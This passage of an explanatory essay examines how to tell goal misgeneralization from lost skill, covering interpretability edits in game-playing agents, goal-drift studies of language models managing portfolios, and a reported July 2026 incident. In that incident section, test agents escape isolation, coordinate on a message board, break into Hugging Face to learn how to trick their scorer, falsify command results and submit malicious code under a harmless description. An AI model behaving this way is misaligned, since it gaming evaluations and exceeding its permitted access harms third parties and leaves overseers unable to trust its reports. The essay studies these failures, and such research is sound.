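The saw edit damaged one skill and left the others intact. Making the saws invisible caused about two and a half times as many failures as the edit did, so the edit did not remove the skill entirely. Hilton and colleagues couldn't make the network much more than half blind to saws without harming its other abilities, and they infer that it has other ways to detect them. The enemy edit was less precise, because it also caused about eight times as many failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can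 change direction.

The saw-blind agent still completed about 87 per cent of levels, so it evidently kept heading the right way. But the coin was at the end of every level, so only a test with the coin placed elsewhere would show whether damage to the skill changes which of the two the agent heads for.

This network did have a feature that responded to coins. At one point its estimate of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. A network can therefore learn to detect coins even if they always appear in the same place. This makes it more plausible that the agents trained by Langosco's group could detect the displaced coin. However, those agents had different networks and played a slightly different version of the game, and their critic showed no sensitivity to coins.

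Features like these may be common only in networks with varied training. Two researchers judged about 20 per cent of the features they examined to be interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84 per cent in networks trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider their explanation, that varied training produces interpretable features, highly unproven. If it is right, the varied training that makes skills robust enough for goal misgeneralization also makes a network easier to interpret.

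### Plans in Sokoban

Newer studies examine networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a network stores a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

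Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed plans of this kind. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, how the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. They then built levels with a short and a long route and used what the probes had learned to push the network's activations towards the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level, so the measure includes competence. The table compares the success rates with those of edits that used random probes, in 200 levels of each type.

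| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most conditions, although their results varied widely. The 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the rates for the third layer are strong. The non-random edits changed the route but not the goal, since the boxes still ended up on the targets. They show that a plan can be changed without ruining the skill that carries it out.

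*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network has 59 "path channels", most of which mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative activations at obstacles cut off paths that won't work. When the researchers erased the memory in the path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory in the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels matter more for skill than the others, but the solve rate doesn't show whether the agent was still trying to push boxes to the targets.

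Another edit made the network better at finding paths without changing its goal, much as a better transition model would improve a planner's path-finding. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The edit was demonstrated on one level, which doesn't show how reliably it works.

The same study also found evidence against a clean split between goal and skills. Where two paths compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other, so the activations that store the plan also help to evaluate it. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, which favours short solutions, but the activations don't register a path's length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they link box and target sooner. This preference, which a designer would normally put in the reward model, comes from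 the timing of the search. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. They found the main planning mechanisms in four more networks, so the evidence for an internal search is good. The evidence for a separately stored objective is weaker, since the path channels both store plans and help to evaluate them.

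### From reading a variable to changing it

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. The experimenter also chooses what the probe looks for, so a "plan" or "goal" that it finds may be only the experimenter's interpretation. This problem arose in Sokoban, where, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, earlier probes drew on the path channels but also on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Their direct edits to the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move as intended in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on a probe. For box movements the gap was small, at 86.3 against 82.5 per cent.

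The usual reply is to intervene on the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, states that if a feature is causal, changing it should change behaviour predictably. The best Heist and Sokoban edits meet this standard. The review also warns that such edits are fragile, because their effects depend on the layer, the strength and the input, and they may accidentally activate a correlated feature.

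An edit can also work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. In Heist, most successful edits at a single location needed activations beyond the 99.9th percentile of their normal range. Setting activations to zero, which is within that range, gives better evidence of how the network normally works. When the experimenters did this in every arm of the cross but one, the agent went to the remaining arm in all their tests. But after they shuffled the items, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained, so the edit controlled where it went and not which item it preferred.

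Intervention therefore shows that a variable affects behaviour, but not whether to call it a goal or information about the world. One way to tell is to test the same edit in many mazes. If the edit makes the mouse seek a gem instead of cheese wherever the two are placed, it is reasonable to say that the mouse's goal has changed. By contrast, an edit that inserts a target location would have to change with every maze.

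Failed edits are also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment on a language model moving through a grid. To redirect the model, the experimenters replaced one layer's activations with those from a run in which the agent or its goal was somewhere else. The model's action never changed in 456 attempts, although the new position called for a different one. The network may have no separate variable for the goal's position, or it may store copies in several layers, so changing one is not enough. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) instead edits up to 250 of a model's components at once and checks whether its output shifts to the predicted sub-goal.

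## Applying the distinction to language-model agents

Even when nobody can find a goal inside a language model, testers can, unlike with a CoinRun agent, ask it to do the intended task, show it a few examples, or question it about its reasons. Further training also takes little compute compared with the original training. But two steps of the diagnosis are harder. A tester can't name the model's goal without specifying the prompt, because the same model pursues different goals under different prompts. It is also often unclear whether a test situation is off-distribution, because the model has trained on so much text.

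Testers can avoid part of this problem by treating the model and its prompt together as the policy. The prompt then states the intended goal, and the distribution shift is any situation the prompt didn't prepare the model for, such as an unfamiliar kind of question or a long series of messages urging it to do something else.

### Two early examples

In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher on arithmetic expressions with between zero and three unknowns. The worked problems in the prompt, which took the place of training data, all had two. Gopher asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a needless question, "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

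The results for one and three unknowns show that Gopher was not just copying the pattern of asking twice. They are weaker evidence that it had a goal, because the rule "always reply to a new expression with a question" predicts the same error and is just as short. Gopher is several generations old, so the example is mainly of historical interest.

Shah and colleagues were less sure how to classify InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. They speculate that its fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, the goal of always giving an informative answer would have earned about as much reward as the intended goal of giving one only when the question is harmless. The advice would then be a case of goal misgeneralization.

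But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the advice. If they did, the reward was wrong, and InstructGPT had learned what the ratings rewarded. One of its developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, which would have made the reward noisy. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. Anyone can check the reward in CoinRun by reading the game's code, but when the reward comes from many people's judgements, a tester has to examine those judgements before attributing a failure to generalization.

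The original GPT-3 responded to the same question with a list of other questions, including "How can I get away with murder?" It had learned to continue text, and more questions of the same kind are a plausible continuation. InstructGPT's fluent reply suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the ability to answer, but a tester who scored only answers would record a lack of ability.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

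Testers can easily put the same question to a language model many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated attempts to split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective and variance with behaviour that serves no stable goal. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

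For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed on each attempt. Suppose two models each pass three out of four tests on every attempt.

| Invented model | Failed test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always the same one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A different one at random each time | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

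The two models have the same score, but only model A fails in a consistent way.

Hägele and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions call for longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the average scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

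Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail unpredictably, as in industrial accidents, than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion depends on bias indicating a wrong goal and variance indicating incoherence, but they correspond only loosely. A model that has learned a false fact gives the same wrong answer every time, so its error is all bias, but it has no wrong goal. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck whenever its view was flipped was also consistently incompetent. Conversely, a model might settle on one of several wrong goals at the start of each attempt and pursue it skilfully, so that its results varied a lot between attempts even though each attempt was coherent.

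Exam questions and programming tests have a correct result to measure against, but nobody designed these to separate the intended goal from a proxy, as moving the coin does. A low bias on them is therefore also limited evidence about what the same models would do if the goal and a proxy required different actions.

One experiment by Hägele and colleagues did have a known objective. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then continued from its own predictions. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps. In this setting, greater size helped goal robustness more than capability robustness.

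They also split bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate wherever designers specify the objective badly, because larger models reduce the other sources of error. InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting might belong to the second part.

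### Drift from an assigned goal

Studies of goal drift come closer to the CoinRun test because they set two goals against each other. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The prompt gave the model a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then encouraged it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, without instructing it to switch, and no investment served both goals.

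Their main drift score compares each run with a baseline run of the same model with the same goal but no pressure. If the model puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. Subtracting removes the effect of any incompetence the model had from the start. The baseline run therefore measures ability before the shift, but only at this task. The researchers did not test general ability before or after the pressure.

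When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models tested had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding a few sentences that told the model this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift. Rewording a prompt is a form of quick tuning, so this is good evidence that the models could still do the intended task under pressure. The change was in what they pursued or how they understood the instruction.

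The stronger prompt did not always prevent drift when models had to pursue the competing goal for a while and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, each representing a quarter of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares throughout 240 runs, including some that began with 64 steps of pursuing the competing goal.

Arike and colleagues tested whether a long conversation alone caused the drift by replacing the period spent on the competing goal with one token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower than in the original runs. This is evidence against the models having simply lost competence as the text grew longer, although a repeated token is easier to ignore than real trading records.

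In another test, they replaced the model's own earlier messages with random strings, and drift rose as these accumulated. They consider this suggestive evidence that models copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. But a model that copied the random strings couldn't use the trading tools at all, and it would still receive the maximum drift score. The score alone can't distinguish this model from one that trades expertly for the wrong goal.

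Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models and a simpler score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investment − unsuitable investment) / total budget

This score runs from 0 to 1, but a model that invests nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that divides its money equally between the two kinds of share. A tester could separate these cases by also reporting the fraction of the budget that the model invested.

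Under pressure for 30 steps, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift. They did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting typically seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively.

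Menon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a longer test in which the goal switched from low emissions to profit. Most models that took over after the switch bought profitable shares with new money but didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited. The researchers interpret this as goal drift, because the prompt explicitly required the model to use its whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. But a model that buys for profit and neglects to sell could equally be pursuing the right goal badly, which would be a capability failure.

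GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently in the simpler takeover test when the prompt stated that the budget included shares already held, so an unclear instruction probably caused its earlier failures there. The same change made little difference to most of the other models. All the models recovered more easily in a simulated emergency department, where they had to sort a queue of patients. The researchers suspect that this was because the task was simpler, which would mean that a lack of skill contributed to the failures in trading. They also mention shorter runs and the models' own biases as possible reasons.

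Their goal-reversal test gives a clearer result. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited the original prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Over the next 10 steps, the models almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently continued to pursue profit. Both evidently kept their trading skill, so the failure was in the goal, though they may not have detected the change to the prompt. Menon and colleagues did not separately test general ability in any of these experiments, so the evidence of skill comes from the trading itself.

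The intended goal can also be disputed. When the user's message directly contradicted the goal in the operator's system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models consistently followed the user. Following the user shows a wrong goal only if the system prompt has priority. A tester has to decide that in advance, as with colour and shape in Maze II.

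### When training changes the goal

Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from a prompt, and they recommend studying goals that models acquire in training. Narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one small kind of task, makes this possible because testers can compare the model before and after the change. Suppose a company tunes a model on sales conversations, and it then recommends expensive products when users ask for impartial advice. If the model also does worse on unrelated tests, the tuning may have damaged its skills. If its scores on those tests haven't dropped and it can still compare products accurately, a change of goal is more likely.

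A tester who compared only scores on an ordinary ability test before and after fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the password-locked models described earlier had lost competence, when their skills were only hidden. The test after fine-tuning therefore has to include a serious attempt to bring out hidden skills.

### An incident in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

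OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They were clearly competent. Most ran on an internal research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The break-in was compatible with more than one goal. That month, The Decoder reported that the agents had aimed to steal solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that they "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary that shares its title with the full report, also gives this as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents did seek solutions, and others sought credentials or shared computing resources, so The Decoder's account was more incomplete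 than wrong.

METR's evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The circumstances supported METR's conclusion. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and many agents were already very confident that theirs was one of them, so they would have had little use for a legitimate solution.

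The reasoning also explained why the agents spent days on other schemes after working out early on how to produce answers the scorer would accept. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents wanted a good score and were mistaken about how the scorer worked, which their behaviour alone could not have shown. An observer who knew how it worked might have concluded instead that they were incompetent or didn't care about their scores.

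METR calls its answers preliminary. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no case of these agents lying but could not rule it out. It also found that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified command results, all of them small and obvious tests by the agents.

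The incident doesn't fit neatly into Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to be capable of the intended task, because an agent given an impossible task was not capable of it. But OpenAI presumably also intended its agents to stay within the rules and give up if they had to, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way in training, so it remains open whether a correct reward generalized badly or training had rewarded similar behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had called in July for companies to investigate both the "motives" behind serious incidents and how the behaviour arose in training.

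### What stated reasoning adds

METR relied mainly on reasoning that the agents wrote while they worked. A tester can also question a model afterwards, as Arike and colleagues did at the end of their trading runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini stated one in a large majority of runs. Across the four models, such statements correlated strongly with the drift scores.

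This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models had special access to their own goals. A model that answers at the end of a run can look back at its trades and infer a goal from them, as an outside observer would. Arike and colleagues chose a task with measurable actions partly to avoid relying on the models' self-reports.

Menon and colleagues found that, under the less explicit prompt, models often wrote messages that agreed with the assigned goal while their investments drifted from it. A tester would have needed the trades to detect the failure and the messages to see evidence that the model had identified the right goal.

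How far a tester can trust a model's written reasoning depends on the conditions in which the model writes it. METR's agents worked hard to disguise their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, possibly because they thought the scorer wouldn't see it. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the models to make it look acceptable. If an agent writes under these conditions that it plans to cheat, it is probably describing its plan accurately.

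Reasoning that shows no bad motive deserves less trust, because a model may leave a motive out. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This conclusion depends on the absence of such motives from what the agents wrote, and on AI analysts that METR feared might be too charitable. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description.

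A model's written reasoning can also influence the goal it describes. Arike and colleagues found that, compared with continuing from its own records, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments are consistent with this pattern. A model may therefore state a goal because it appears in the earlier text, then pursue that goal because it has stated it.

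Stated goals are most useful when they lead to predictions testers can check. If the agents in the July incident wanted information about the scorer, they should have lost interest in Hugging Face once they found none there. An agent that had coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the evaluation, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards. Many other agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, so the fall in activity is weak evidence about what they wanted. METR could not repeat the situation with the main model under different prompts because OpenAI had withdrawn that model even from its own researchers.
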